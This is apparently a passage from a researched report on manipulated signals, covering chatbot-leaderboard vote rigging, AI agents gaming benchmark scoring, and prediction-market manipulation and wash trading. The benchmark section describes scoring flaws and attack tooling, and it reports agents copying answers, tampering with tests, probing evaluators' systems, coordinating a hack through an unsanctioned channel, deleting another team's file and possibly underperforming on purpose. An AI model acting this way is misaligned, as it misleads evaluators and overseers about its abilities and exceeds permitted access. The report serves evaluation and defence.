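Checking voters does little against selective prompting, because the votes can be honest. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that many Croatian prompts together would count no more than any other group. But someone has to choose the groups, and a manipulator can look for a subject that has no group of its own. Equal weights could also make small groups easier to exploit. If a language with 50 votes counted as much as English, a few dozen selected prompts in that language could outweigh thousands in English.

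They also describe a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which each additional contest on a similar prompt has less effect. This avoids fixed groups, but it requires comparing every prompt and response with the others, which could take a lot of computation on a large leaderboard. They have not tested how well it works.

Against added models, the simplest defence is to prevent developers from submitting many similar ones at once, although some developers have good reasons to offer several versions. Fleisig and colleagues tested a more general remedy that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models:

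*Weight of a win = (1 − β) + β ÷ rank of the winner*

If β is zero, every win counts equally, as it does now. At 0.75, a win by the top model has a weight of 1, a win by the tenth-ranked model 0.325, and a win by the 50th 0.265. The largest rise from added models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the change limits extreme cases without making the typical model harder to move. The weighting also reversed the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models even when nobody was cheating. Setting β to 1 was worse than 0.75, with a largest rise of 12 places and an average of 4.39.

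Two Pacific island countries have used similar counting methods in real elections. In Kiribati, each step up a voter's list is worth the same, and politicians have successfully used insincere votes and extra candidates. Nauru gives much more weight to a voter's top choices, and the same tactics seem far less effective there. This makes the weighted formula promising for leaderboards, but Fleisig and colleagues have tested it only against added models, not against false votes or selective prompting.

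## Benchmark scores earned without the ability

Automated benchmarks have no voters to impersonate, but an AI agent can exploit a weakness in the program that marks the answers and get a high score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### How a program marks an agent's work

SWE-bench, a widely cited coding benchmark, gives an agent real bug reports from software projects. For each report, the agent submits a change to the project's code. The benchmark applies the change to a copy of the project inside a container, a closed-off space on a computer, and runs a set of tests. The agent's score is the percentage of reports for which the tests pass.

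Scoring an agent with tests works only if the agent can't influence them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can influence the tests on SWE-bench, because the benchmark accepts the results that come out of the container where the tests run, and the agent's submission can alter those results.

A chatbot answering multiple-choice questions has little opportunity to earn a score without the ability being tested, but agents can write and run programs, edit files and often search the internet. *Background*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports, for example, that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

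### Three causes of a false score

Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, which can include a public benchmark and its solutions, so a model may be tested on questions whose answers were in its training data. This problem, known as contamination, is often accidental. Developers can also tune a model to a test.

Reward hacking happens during the test, when the agent finds a hidden answer or fools the scoring program. It is the only one of the three that an agent can do without any person intending it.

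Each cause needs its own evidence. A transcript, the record of what an agent did during a run, can show the agent downloading an answer, but it can't show what the developer trained the model on. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) checked nine setups on a public leaderboard for leaks through training, searches during the test, and the software around the model. They confirmed incidents in four setups and could not rule out any of the three routes in any setup. They also tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 100 benchmark tasks, each paired with a matched task. It scored ten points higher on the benchmark tasks, which might suggest contamination, but the margin of error included zero.

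People sometimes cheat directly, as OpenBlock did with its agent OB-1. The team behind Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, removed OB-1 from its live leaderboard because the agent's program contained encrypted solutions. OpenBlock apologised publicly. In several runs of another entry, ForgeCode, the agent downloaded solutions from the internet, which could have happened without anyone at the company behind ForgeCode planning it. The team gave those runs a score of zero, its penalty for reward hacking, but did not remove the entry.

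### Near-perfect scores with no task solved

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that they had built an AI agent to attack eight popular agent benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the agent solved no tasks on any of the benchmarks, yet it scored 100% on five, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (a test of using a desktop computer).

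Wang and colleagues extended this work to ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks in total. Their tool, BenchJack, directs an AI coding agent to study a benchmark's software, list its flaws and build an attack. The attacks got near-perfect scores on nine benchmarks and below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, again without solving any tasks. OSWorld was among the nine, so the first attack's 73% score there reflected the limits of that attack, and the other 27% of tasks were not secure either.

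Researchers ran these tests in a sandbox, not on live leaderboards. The rules were fairly realistic, because each attack had to run through the benchmark's official software and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. But BenchJack could study the scoring code in advance with the sole aim of beating it, whereas an ordinary agent starts with a task to solve and may never look for a flaw.

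BenchJack found 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. The last column shows the number of benchmarks in which each class was a main flaw behind the attack. Four benchmarks had two main flaws.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---:|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scoring program share an environment | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solutions | 2 |
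| Remote code execution | The scoring program runs material that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Prompt injection | Text in an answer can sway an AI model that marks it | 0 |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords earn marks without a right answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The rule rewards something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scoring program accepts results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
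| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it does not need | 0 |

The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to its security, because most of the flaws affected either one task or every task. A benchmark with 20 faulty tasks out of 500 may still give a roughly correct score, but a single isolation failure can make all 500 worthless.

### Repairs that lasted and repairs that didn't

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original attacks almost completely stopped working, but BenchJack found new ways to hack the repaired versions. Only four repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, remained highly vulnerable.

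The benchmarks that were hard to repair tended to have risky designs, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same process. Fixing individual bugs can't separate the two, so these benchmarks need a redesign.

For the four benchmarks that had responded best, the researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair three times. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, where BenchJack could no longer find an attack. A different agent might still find one, because the same coding tool, Claude Code, did both the attacking and the repairing. The result is encouraging for benchmarks with a sound basic design, but it also means that a statement such as "we have fixed the reported problem" is weak reassurance unless someone has attacked the repaired version.

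### Whether agents cheat in ordinary runs

The audits found weak test software, but that does not mean published scores are false. AI Beat (2026) noted that the Berkeley researchers avoided claiming that the leading models had cheated. Most agents may simply do the task without exploiting these weaknesses.

CAISI staff used an AI tool to search the logs of past evaluations for successes achieved by cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports such successes in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had looked up the solution in 0.1% of logs and gamed the scoring in 0.2%. The rate was 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, where some agents crashed a server by brute force instead of exploiting the intended weakness. CAISI describes all of these figures as lower bounds.

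A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every transcript. Without special instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Agents therefore passed by cheating in about 15% of runs, roughly 50 times CAISI's rate for Cybench. The gap suggests that a search of old logs can miss a lot of cheating, but it doesn't show that agents became 50 times more dishonest, because the studies used different models and detection methods.

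Kouremetis's 26.1% probably understates the models' ability, since an agent that copied an answer might have been able to find it without copying. Their ability is better estimated as somewhere between 26.1% and 41.5%.

The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues note that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying them from the project's edit history. Removing all of those answers would leave about 61%, but the corrected score was 76.2%, presumably because the model could solve many of the same tasks without copying. Copying therefore raised the published score by about 5 percentage points.

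Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined had attempted to cheat at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI examined five models, and GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The agent tried to get into AISI's own systems by running code on an outside internet service, and set off a security alert.

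These figures count attempts, including failed ones. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing any capability result, and AISI says that, to its knowledge, cheating has not inflated those results. Careful evaluators can therefore prevent cheating from distorting the scores they report.

Sometimes careful review is not enough. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would take) at which it succeeds half the time. The model cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

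| Treatment of cheated runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally uses the first method but did not consider any of the three results robust. If a regulator required extra safeguards for models above 40 hours (an invented threshold), whether the model needed them would depend on how cheating was treated. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores and the general trend in AI progress to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

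### Large differences between models

The safety company Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed results for 20 models in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

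The 62.8% comes from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to measure cheating, so it is not an estimate of how many of that model's published scores are false. Some of the scenarios involve misconduct unrelated to benchmarks. In one, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was using. The tracker is better evidence that models differ in how often they cheat, which matters a great deal for rankings.

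Suppose that an agent can honestly solve a share *s* of the tasks and successfully cheats on a share *h* of the rest. Its score is then

*Score = s + (1 − s) × h*

If two agents could each solve 40% of the tasks, but one cheated on 1% of the remaining tasks and the other on 60%, they would score 40.6% and 76%. A buyer would wrongly conclude that the second agent was much more capable. If the scoring were secure, both would score 40%.

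It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that a model's training matters more than its ability. But CAISI reports that more capable models generally cheated more when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave them tasks that nobody could pass honestly. The low cheating rates of OpenAI's newest models suggest that developers can reduce cheating, at least in Gray Swan's scenarios.

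Agents may also break rules together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and benchmarks.

Controlled experiments suggest that cheating can spread by example. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's successful cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared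 with 2% of the others. A benchmark that lets agents read earlier submissions could therefore spread one agent's shortcut to many others, even if the first cheating submission is disqualified.

### Scores that are too low

An inflated score is the main danger for a company choosing a coding assistant. For a government testing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, a score that is too low is more dangerous, because the government might allow the model's release without the necessary safeguards. An inflated score on the same test could needlessly delay the release.

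Faulty tasks are a common cause of low scores. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Some had time or memory limits too tight for a valid solution, some relied on outside software that had changed, and some had instructions that did not match the tests. If all 28 had been impossible to pass, a perfect agent would have scored 69%. After the repairs, agents had solved every task at least once.

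An outdated answer key can also make a correct answer fail. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found this problem in the OSWorld benchmark, and reports that more than half of the benchmarks it examined had implementation flaws. Other errors can raise scores, as on τ-bench, where an agent could pass some tasks by doing nothing.

Agents may stop too early or refuse a task. METR (2025) published a set of transcripts, including 32 in which agents gave up with plenty of resources left, although nobody had told them to. In the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, refusals account for many of the remaining errors. On a test of dangerous abilities, a refusal may show that a safeguard works, but it doesn't show what the model could do if someone got around the safeguard. An assessor should ask whether the evaluators also tested a version that doesn't refuse. A model could also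 underperform deliberately, which would make a low score look like a lack of ability.

Efforts to prevent cheating can make scores too low. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recounts that CAISI had told agents not to look up any additional information about a software weakness, but later decided that they should be able to download and inspect the software's source code, as human experts often would. Marking every cheated run as a failure also makes scores too low when the agent could have passed honestly. For a decision about dangerous abilities, METR's 71-hour estimate is therefore useful alongside its 11.3-hour one, even though the 71-hour estimate has an enormous margin of error.

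### What an assessor can ask for

Scoring should take place in a separate environment that the agent can't reach, with clean copies of the test files. The checklist by Wang and colleagues has 30 yes-or-no questions about such safeguards, which a benchmark's developer should be able to answer. Wang and colleagues also recommend attacking a benchmark before release. A very easy check is to enter an agent that does nothing and see whether it scores zero.

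Private test items make it harder for a model to memorise the answers or find them online, which is why Gray Swan keeps its items private. Private items offer less protection against an agent that tampers with the scoring. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. CAISI suggests, as a compromise, that evaluators publish transcripts for a representative part of the test and keep the rest private.

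Published transcripts let other people look for cheating that the evaluator missed. SWE-bench hosts the records of leaderboard entries, so when users discovered that agents could find answers in a project's edit history, they could check which scores this had affected. Terminal-Bench now requires transcripts of all passing runs and has an AI agent review them.

Reading a small sample is not enough to rule out rare cheating. If agents cheat in a share *c* of runs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen transcripts contain no cheating is

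*Chance of missing it = (1 − c)^n*

If 1% of transcripts contain cheating, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing none. Reducing that chance to 5% would require reading about 300 transcripts, or about 1,000 if the rate were 0.3%. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every cheat.

Reviewers should look mainly at what the agent did. AISI found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, and that when asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an attempt to cheat only if the agent's commands show its purpose. AI reviewers read every run, and people check each counted finding. The published audit also lists 11 borderline cases left out of the count, so outsiders can dispute specific decisions.

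Another way to test the reviewers is to plant shortcuts that automatically leave a trace when an agent uses them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts Terminal-Bench in this way, so cheating can be measured without relying on an AI judge's opinion. However, planted shortcuts catch only the agents that take them, and an agent might find a shortcut that nobody planted.

Clear rules also reduce cheating, but an assessor should not rely on them alone. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings.

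Developers can do many of these checks themselves. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all four agent benchmarks its developer used were vulnerable to cheating. The developer removed leaked answers, reviewed its models' runs and found no significant reward hacking. This is much better than publishing a score without comment, but the developer had an interest in the result because it was judging its own models.

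An outside rerun would provide stronger evidence if the evaluator repairs the scoring first. Otherwise the rerun could reproduce the same false score. The evaluator also needs to use the same time limits and internet access as the original run, or explain the differences. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered this only by reading their transcripts.

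The assessor should also ask who could block publication. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

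## Telling manipulation from news and conviction

A benchmark transcript can show an agent downloading an answer, but a market's trading record shows only which accounts traded, when and at what price. An assessor who sees a price jump has to infer the reason from indirect evidence.

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) identifies 44,976 price changes of at least five percentage points that came with unusually heavy buying or selling in one direction, across 9,590 markets in 2024 and 2025. Checking them all at an hour each would take one full-time investigator about 22 years. Ibrahim and Zaki stress that their method doesn't identify manipulation, because news, well-informed traders and ordinary trading in a thin market can all produce the same pattern.

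### Questions to ask about a sudden change

An assessor can start by looking for news that came out just before the change. A lack of news is only weak evidence of manipulation, because some traders learn things before the public does. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) reports that bets on a war spiked an hour before the American strikes began. Anyone who dismissed those bets for lack of public news would have ignored a correct warning.

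The order of events can also be hard to establish. In November 2026 The New York Times reported that researchers had flagged large bets a trader had placed on Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan before favourable polls came out. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, matched deposits to trades and found that the same person may have bet $153,000 on the Nebraska race about ten minutes after its poll appeared. The trader also had a history of large gambles, and held the bets until the election instead of selling when the polls came out. Two experts who reviewed these findings saw no strong sign of foul play.

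If comparable sources also moved, news is the likely cause, provided they don't copy one another. In October 2024, other betting markets shifted towards Trump after Polymarket did, while the polls remained about even, according to Political Wire's *A Mystery $30 Million Wave of Pro-Trump Bets* (2024). Those markets may have been following Polymarket. Traders who profit from price gaps between sites also spread a manipulated price change from one site to another. Polls are a better comparison because their respondents aren't trying to match a price.

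The assessor should then find out how many accounts caused the change and compare this with what is normal. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money committed, so a concentrated market is not suspicious in itself. A sudden rise in concentration is stronger evidence of manipulation, especially if the accounts are new and share a source of funds.

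If later traders quickly reverse a price change, a large order probably caused it. But forced changes can last for weeks, as the Manifold experiments showed, so a price that doesn't revert may still be wrong.

Finally, the assessor should ask who had a stake in a decision that depended on the signal. A motive doesn't prove manipulation, but it justifies a closer look, particularly if the signal changed just before an official was due to read it.

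### The Romney trader of 2012

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, studied every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election. Their data identified accounts only by number. One account lost nearly $6.9 million betting on Mitt Romney, by far the largest loss in the market. In the last two weeks it supplied about a third of all the money bet on him.

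On election day this account kept the price from moving. That afternoon the order book contained offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices equivalent to a 28–30% chance, and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70–71%. Other traders could not push Obama's price higher until they had bought everything on offer at 70. Doing so in the evening would have cost more than $100,000, and they had no way to send money to Intrade at short notice.

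Obama's odds rose on Betfair, a larger exchange, but barely moved on Intrade for hours. The account spent over $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold the Intrade price steady. It stopped at about 9 p.m., just as voting ended in Colorado, and the Intrade price jumped to Betfair's level.

A detector of sudden changes would have missed the hours of distortion and might then have flagged the correction. The comparison with Betfair was far more useful.

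Rothschild and Sethi considered three explanations. The trader may have believed that Romney would win, but Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, so a believer should have bought there. Betfair was harder and more expensive to use, though, especially for Americans, so the trader may still have believed it. The trader may instead have been hedging against losses elsewhere. In 2004 share prices had risen with the Republican candidate's chances, so a Romney bet might have protected someone who stood to lose if shares rose. But in 2012 shares fell slightly when Obama did badly in the first debate, so the bet would have been a poor hedge. The remaining explanation is that the trader wanted to make Romney look competitive, to keep up donations, morale and turnout.

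Of all traders, 87% never switched sides, so betting in only one direction was not suspicious. The trader's huge standing offers are better evidence of manipulation, because such offers are risky while election results are coming in, when anyone with fresher news can trade against them. Rothschild and Sethi call the evidence inconclusive, though in another draft they describe "a sustained and modestly successful attempt at manipulation". Manipulation seems the most likely explanation. The records don't show whether the trader placed the orders by hand or with a script.

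If the aim was to change the election, it probably failed. Observers posted screenshots of the strange order book that afternoon, and anyone could see that Betfair's odds were different.

### The French trader of 2024

Théo's bets on Trump had several of the same warning signs. The Wall Street Journal reported that his four known accounts held about a quarter of the bets on an Electoral College win for Trump and more than 40% of the bets on a popular-vote win. He had opened three of the accounts to hide how much he was buying. Nothing in the polls obviously explained the rise in Trump's odds.

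But Théo also tried to avoid moving the price. He spread his bets over days and weeks, and said he opened the extra accounts because other traders stopped offering good prices when they saw his first account buying. An investor who wants cheap shares has good reason to do this. A manipulator who wants higher odds would usually welcome a jump, though a careful one might buy slowly to make the rise look natural.

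Some of this evidence comes only from Théo himself. The Journal could not confirm that the money was his own or rule out links to Trump's allies. His gradual buying is stronger evidence because Polymarket's trades are public. Together with the poll he commissioned, it makes it much more likely that he sincerely believed in his bet than that the Romney trader did.

### Trading with oneself

Wash traders inflate trading volume by trading between accounts they control, or with partners, without taking any real risk. The high volume can falsely reassure observers because it suggests that many people have examined the price and bet on their opinions.

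Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for wash trading on Polymarket in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, a study led by Columbia University researchers and first released in November 2025. Simple detectors search for two accounts passing the same shares back and forth, which wash traders can avoid by using more accounts. Sirolly and colleagues started from a pattern that is harder to avoid. Wash traders keep closing their positions and trade mostly with others who do the same.

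Their method first scores each wallet by how often it closes its positions. It then repeatedly replaces that score with a weighted average of the wallet's original score and its trading partners' current scores, until the scores settle. Suppose, for illustration, that the two parts have equal weight. Two wallets that close every position and trade only with each other start at 1 and stay there. A market maker that closes every position also starts at 1, but if its customers have scores of 0.1, its score falls to 0.55 in the first round. The method flags trades between wallets whose final scores are high.

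It classified nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 as likely wash trading, and flagged 14% of wallets. The suspected share of weekly volume peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% that October. Over the whole period, the share was 45% in sports markets and 17% in election markets.

These are estimates, since nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check them against. Fortune (2024) reported that an earlier analysis by the firm Chaos Labs put the share at about a third in the 2024 presidential market. Even so, some individual cases are hard to explain innocently. A group of 200 wallets with names beginning "MAY" traded more than 116 million shares, almost entirely with each other, and lost a total of $57.86.

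The wash traders were probably not trying to change any forecast. Polymarket charged no trading fees and was expected to reward active users with a new cryptocurrency, so traders could profit from faking volume. The trading took place on the live site. It was fast and repetitive, which suggests scripts, though some of it may have been manual. There is no evidence that AI agents were involved.

Whatever the motive, the volume these traders created does not show how reliable a price is. In one market, 16 wallets passed the same 95 shares along a chain of 985 trades, which added about 94,000 shares to the volume without adding any information. Very cheap shares made volume even easier to inflate, because Polymarket's volume figures counted each share as a dollar. A trade of 100,000 shares at a tenth of a cent each would have cost $100 but appeared as $100,000.

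Polymarket's home page ranked markets by their volume over the previous 24 hours, so fake trades could draw attention to a market. Open interest, the value of bets that have not yet settled, is more expensive to fake because the money stays tied up. When a large number of new wallets appeared in late 2024, open interest didn't rise with them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000 markets are manipulated, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 18 of the 20 manipulated markets and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are right.

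In general, if *b* is the share of markets that are manipulated, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of honest markets it wrongly flags, then

*Share of flags that are right = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)*

The table keeps *d* at 90%.

| Markets manipulated | Flags that are right if *f* = 5% | Flags that are right if *f* = 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 3% | 15% |
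| 2% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | 67% | 91% |

A flag is therefore only a reason to investigate. A second check with the same error rates would leave about 16 true flags and between two and three false ones, so 87% of the remaining flags would be correct. These figures hold only if the two checks make independent mistakes. Two tests of the same price movement would often be wrong together, whereas comparing with polls or searching for shared funding adds new evidence.

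Asking who has a stake also helps, because manipulation should be more common in markets where someone would gain from it. For insider trading, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) similarly recommends that regulators judge flags separately in market categories where inside information is likely to matter.

A detector's real error rates are hard to know. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) explains that confirmed cases of manipulation are scarce, so many studies test their detectors on simulated ones. Real manipulators try to look like ordinary traders, so these tests may overstate how many manipulators a detector would catch. The false-alarm rate is uncertain too, because a market with no recorded manipulation may have been manipulated without anyone noticing.

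### What platforms catch

Platforms know more than outsiders because they can see devices, payments and sometimes verified identities. By late October 2026, Polymarket had investigated "dozens" of bets on the midterm elections and referred at least two cases to the CFTC, according to an unnamed source cited by NPR. Its team of 16 was receiving hundreds of alerts a day from its election surveillance system. Several alerts can concern one trader, but with only dozens of investigations, most alerts probably did not lead to one.

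Shana Bautista, who leads the investigations, said her team had always been able to "potentially" identify the people behind the cases it worked on, but that can't include anyone the team never noticed.

Most of the published results concern insider trading. Kalshi reported 200 investigations in a year, of which more than a dozen became active cases. One was against a candidate for governor of California who had bet about $200 on his own race. According to The Defiant's *Kalshi Reports 150+ Insider-Trading Investigations in Q1, Rolls Out Employer Checks*, the first three months of 2026 alone brought over 150 new insider-trading investigations at Kalshi, which also stopped more than 100 trades and passed at least 20 cases to law enforcement. The increase could come from more insider trading, more betting or better surveillance. Insiders can also pass on tips by word of mouth, which trading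 platforms cannot detect.

These figures are only partly relevant to an official relying on a price, because insider trading usually makes the price more accurate. NPR reports that Polymarket's election investigations covered both insider trading and manipulation, but does not say how many involved each.

Regulators don't always distinguish manipulation from trading on news or conviction in the same way. The CFTC ordered the former congressman George Santos to pay $35,000 to settle claims that he had manipulated a market on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address, according to Law360's *CFTC Fines George Santos Over Prediction Market Trades*. Santos, who had bet against his own attendance, also received a three-year trading ban. Someone who bets on their own decision knows more than anyone else about the outcome, so the case shows little about how well regulators catch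 people who push prices away from the truth.

### When the answer comes too late

Investigators can punish a trader months later, but they can't undo a decision based on the price. Wash trading on Polymarket peaked in December 2024, and the Columbia study appeared 11 months later. Amanda Fischer of Better Markets said in an NPR report that platforms claim to "catch people after the fact", but that the consequences for elections are grave.

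Ibrahim and Zaki found that journalists cited a market's odds about a third more often in the three days after a sharp move than in that market's ordinary weeks. The same event may have caused both the move and the coverage. Either way, journalists usually don't update an article if the price later goes back, so an official may read the old odds long afterwards.

In the same study, journalists cited 0.55% of sharp moves within a week in the least prominent fifth of markets, compared with 6.93% in the most prominent fifth. Platforms monitoring markets in real time should therefore start with the prominent ones when an investigator has only a few hours, unless an official is known to follow an obscure one.

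Late detection still has some value because it raises a manipulator's risk of exposure and gives an institution reason not to trust the same source next time. But reversion can take weeks to appear, so someone who has to decide today must rely on the other questions.

### Agents that vary their behaviour

Scripts are often easy to spot because they repeat the same amounts, intervals or wording. Wash traders on Polymarket have already disguised their trades by changing prices, splitting orders and mixing in genuine bets. An AI agent could do this for every account, and adjust its behaviour when the platform blocked one. It could also practise against any published detector, just as it could against published tests for AI respondents in surveys. There is no known case of an agent doing this on a live prediction market.

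If such agents cut the detector's catch rate from 90% to 30% in the earlier example, it would flag six manipulated markets and 49 honest ones, so only 11% of its flags would be right. The absence of a flag would also be weaker evidence that a market is honest. About 1.5% of unflagged markets would be manipulated, up from about 0.2% before and not much below the 2% among all markets.

Honest agents could make manipulation harder to identify. If hundreds of traders use the same model, their agents may read an article at the same moment and place similar bets, which would look like one person operating many accounts.

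Detectors are harder to evade when they look for something the manipulator can't avoid doing. A wash trader can vary the size and timing of trades but must still end up with almost no risk, which is why the Columbia method can catch patterns that simpler methods miss. Someone pushing up a price can use 50 agents with different trading patterns, but their combined trades must still push in one direction, and someone has to fund them. Agents can also help investigators by comparing a suspicious price with news and other markets within minutes. Tracing the money is harder to automate because payment records are often private.

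## Choosing safeguards and using the signal in a decision

Investigators often identify manipulation only after an official has acted on the signal. An institution can reduce that risk by making the signal harder to distort or by not basing the decision on any one number. It usually has more control over its own decision rule, because the platform chooses the safeguards.

### One account for each person

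An identity check makes a sybil attack harder, because the manipulator needs documents or a helper for every account. It doesn't stop a rich trader who uses their own name, or employees who all follow the same instruction. Manipulators can also move to a platform that doesn't check identities. NPR reports that Polymarket's American exchange requires real identities, but its larger international site lets people trade anonymously with cryptocurrency.

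Kalshi tried a narrower check before the 2026 midterm elections, blocking campaign staff whose names appeared in federal election records. It said it had stopped dozens, but at least one staffer told NPR they had got around the block. Identity checks also reduce honest users' privacy, and some users could lose their jobs if a list of who bet on what leaked.

In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way for websites to limit each person's accounts without collecting names. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. The person's phone then uses the credential to produce a different pseudonym for each website. A site sees the same pseudonym whenever that person returns, so it can refuse a second account. Two sites can't tell from the pseudonyms that they share a user, and the issuer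 can't track the person across sites either.

Two large systems partly achieve this. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises to check that they haven't signed up before. It had verified more than ten million people by 2025, but privacy regulators in Spain and Hong Kong had ordered it to stop collecting scans there. European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet can prove a fact such as someone's age without revealing their name, but the law doesn't guarantee that each person has only one pseudonym per site, which a poll or leaderboard would need.

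A credential shows that a real person obtained the account, but not that the same person is using it. If people rented out their credentials for $30 each (an invented price), an attacker would pay $390 for the 13 accounts that could outweigh 100 older forecasts on Metaculus, and $600,000 to send 20,000 comments to a public consultation from separate accounts. Credentials therefore protect much better against attacks that need thousands of accounts than against those that need a dozen. Accepting several issuers weakens the limit of one account per person, because someone with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts.

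Credentials would not keep out AI agents, because a holder can let an agent use the account. This matters less than it seems for a vote or a forecast, because a person with an agent still has only one account. However, many such agents might make the same mistakes.

### Deposits, limits and subsidies

A platform can ask each user for a refundable deposit. The expected cost of a fake account is roughly the deposit multiplied by the chance of losing it. With a $20 deposit and a 30% chance of detection, someone running 1,000 fake accounts would tie up $20,000 and lose $6,000 on average, while someone running 13 would lose only $78. Honest users get their money back unless they are banned by mistake, but a $20 deposit could keep out a student or someone in a poor country.

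Position limits cap how much one trader can stake. The Iowa Electronic Markets have long used a limit of $500. Such a limit would have stopped one Polymarket account from betting $44,000 on Matt Mahan, but without identity checks the owner could have split the bet across 88 accounts. Limits also make it harder for informed traders to correct a distorted price, since ten of them can stake only $5,000 against $25,000 from 50 of a candidate's fans.

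An institution that subsidises liquidity to make a price harder to move should consider that some of the money may go to employees trading on confidential information. In a market on a disaster, more liquidity also means that someone who could cause the disaster could make more money by doing so, so a subsidy there needs a limit on the position each trader can hold.

### Panels, disclosure and audits

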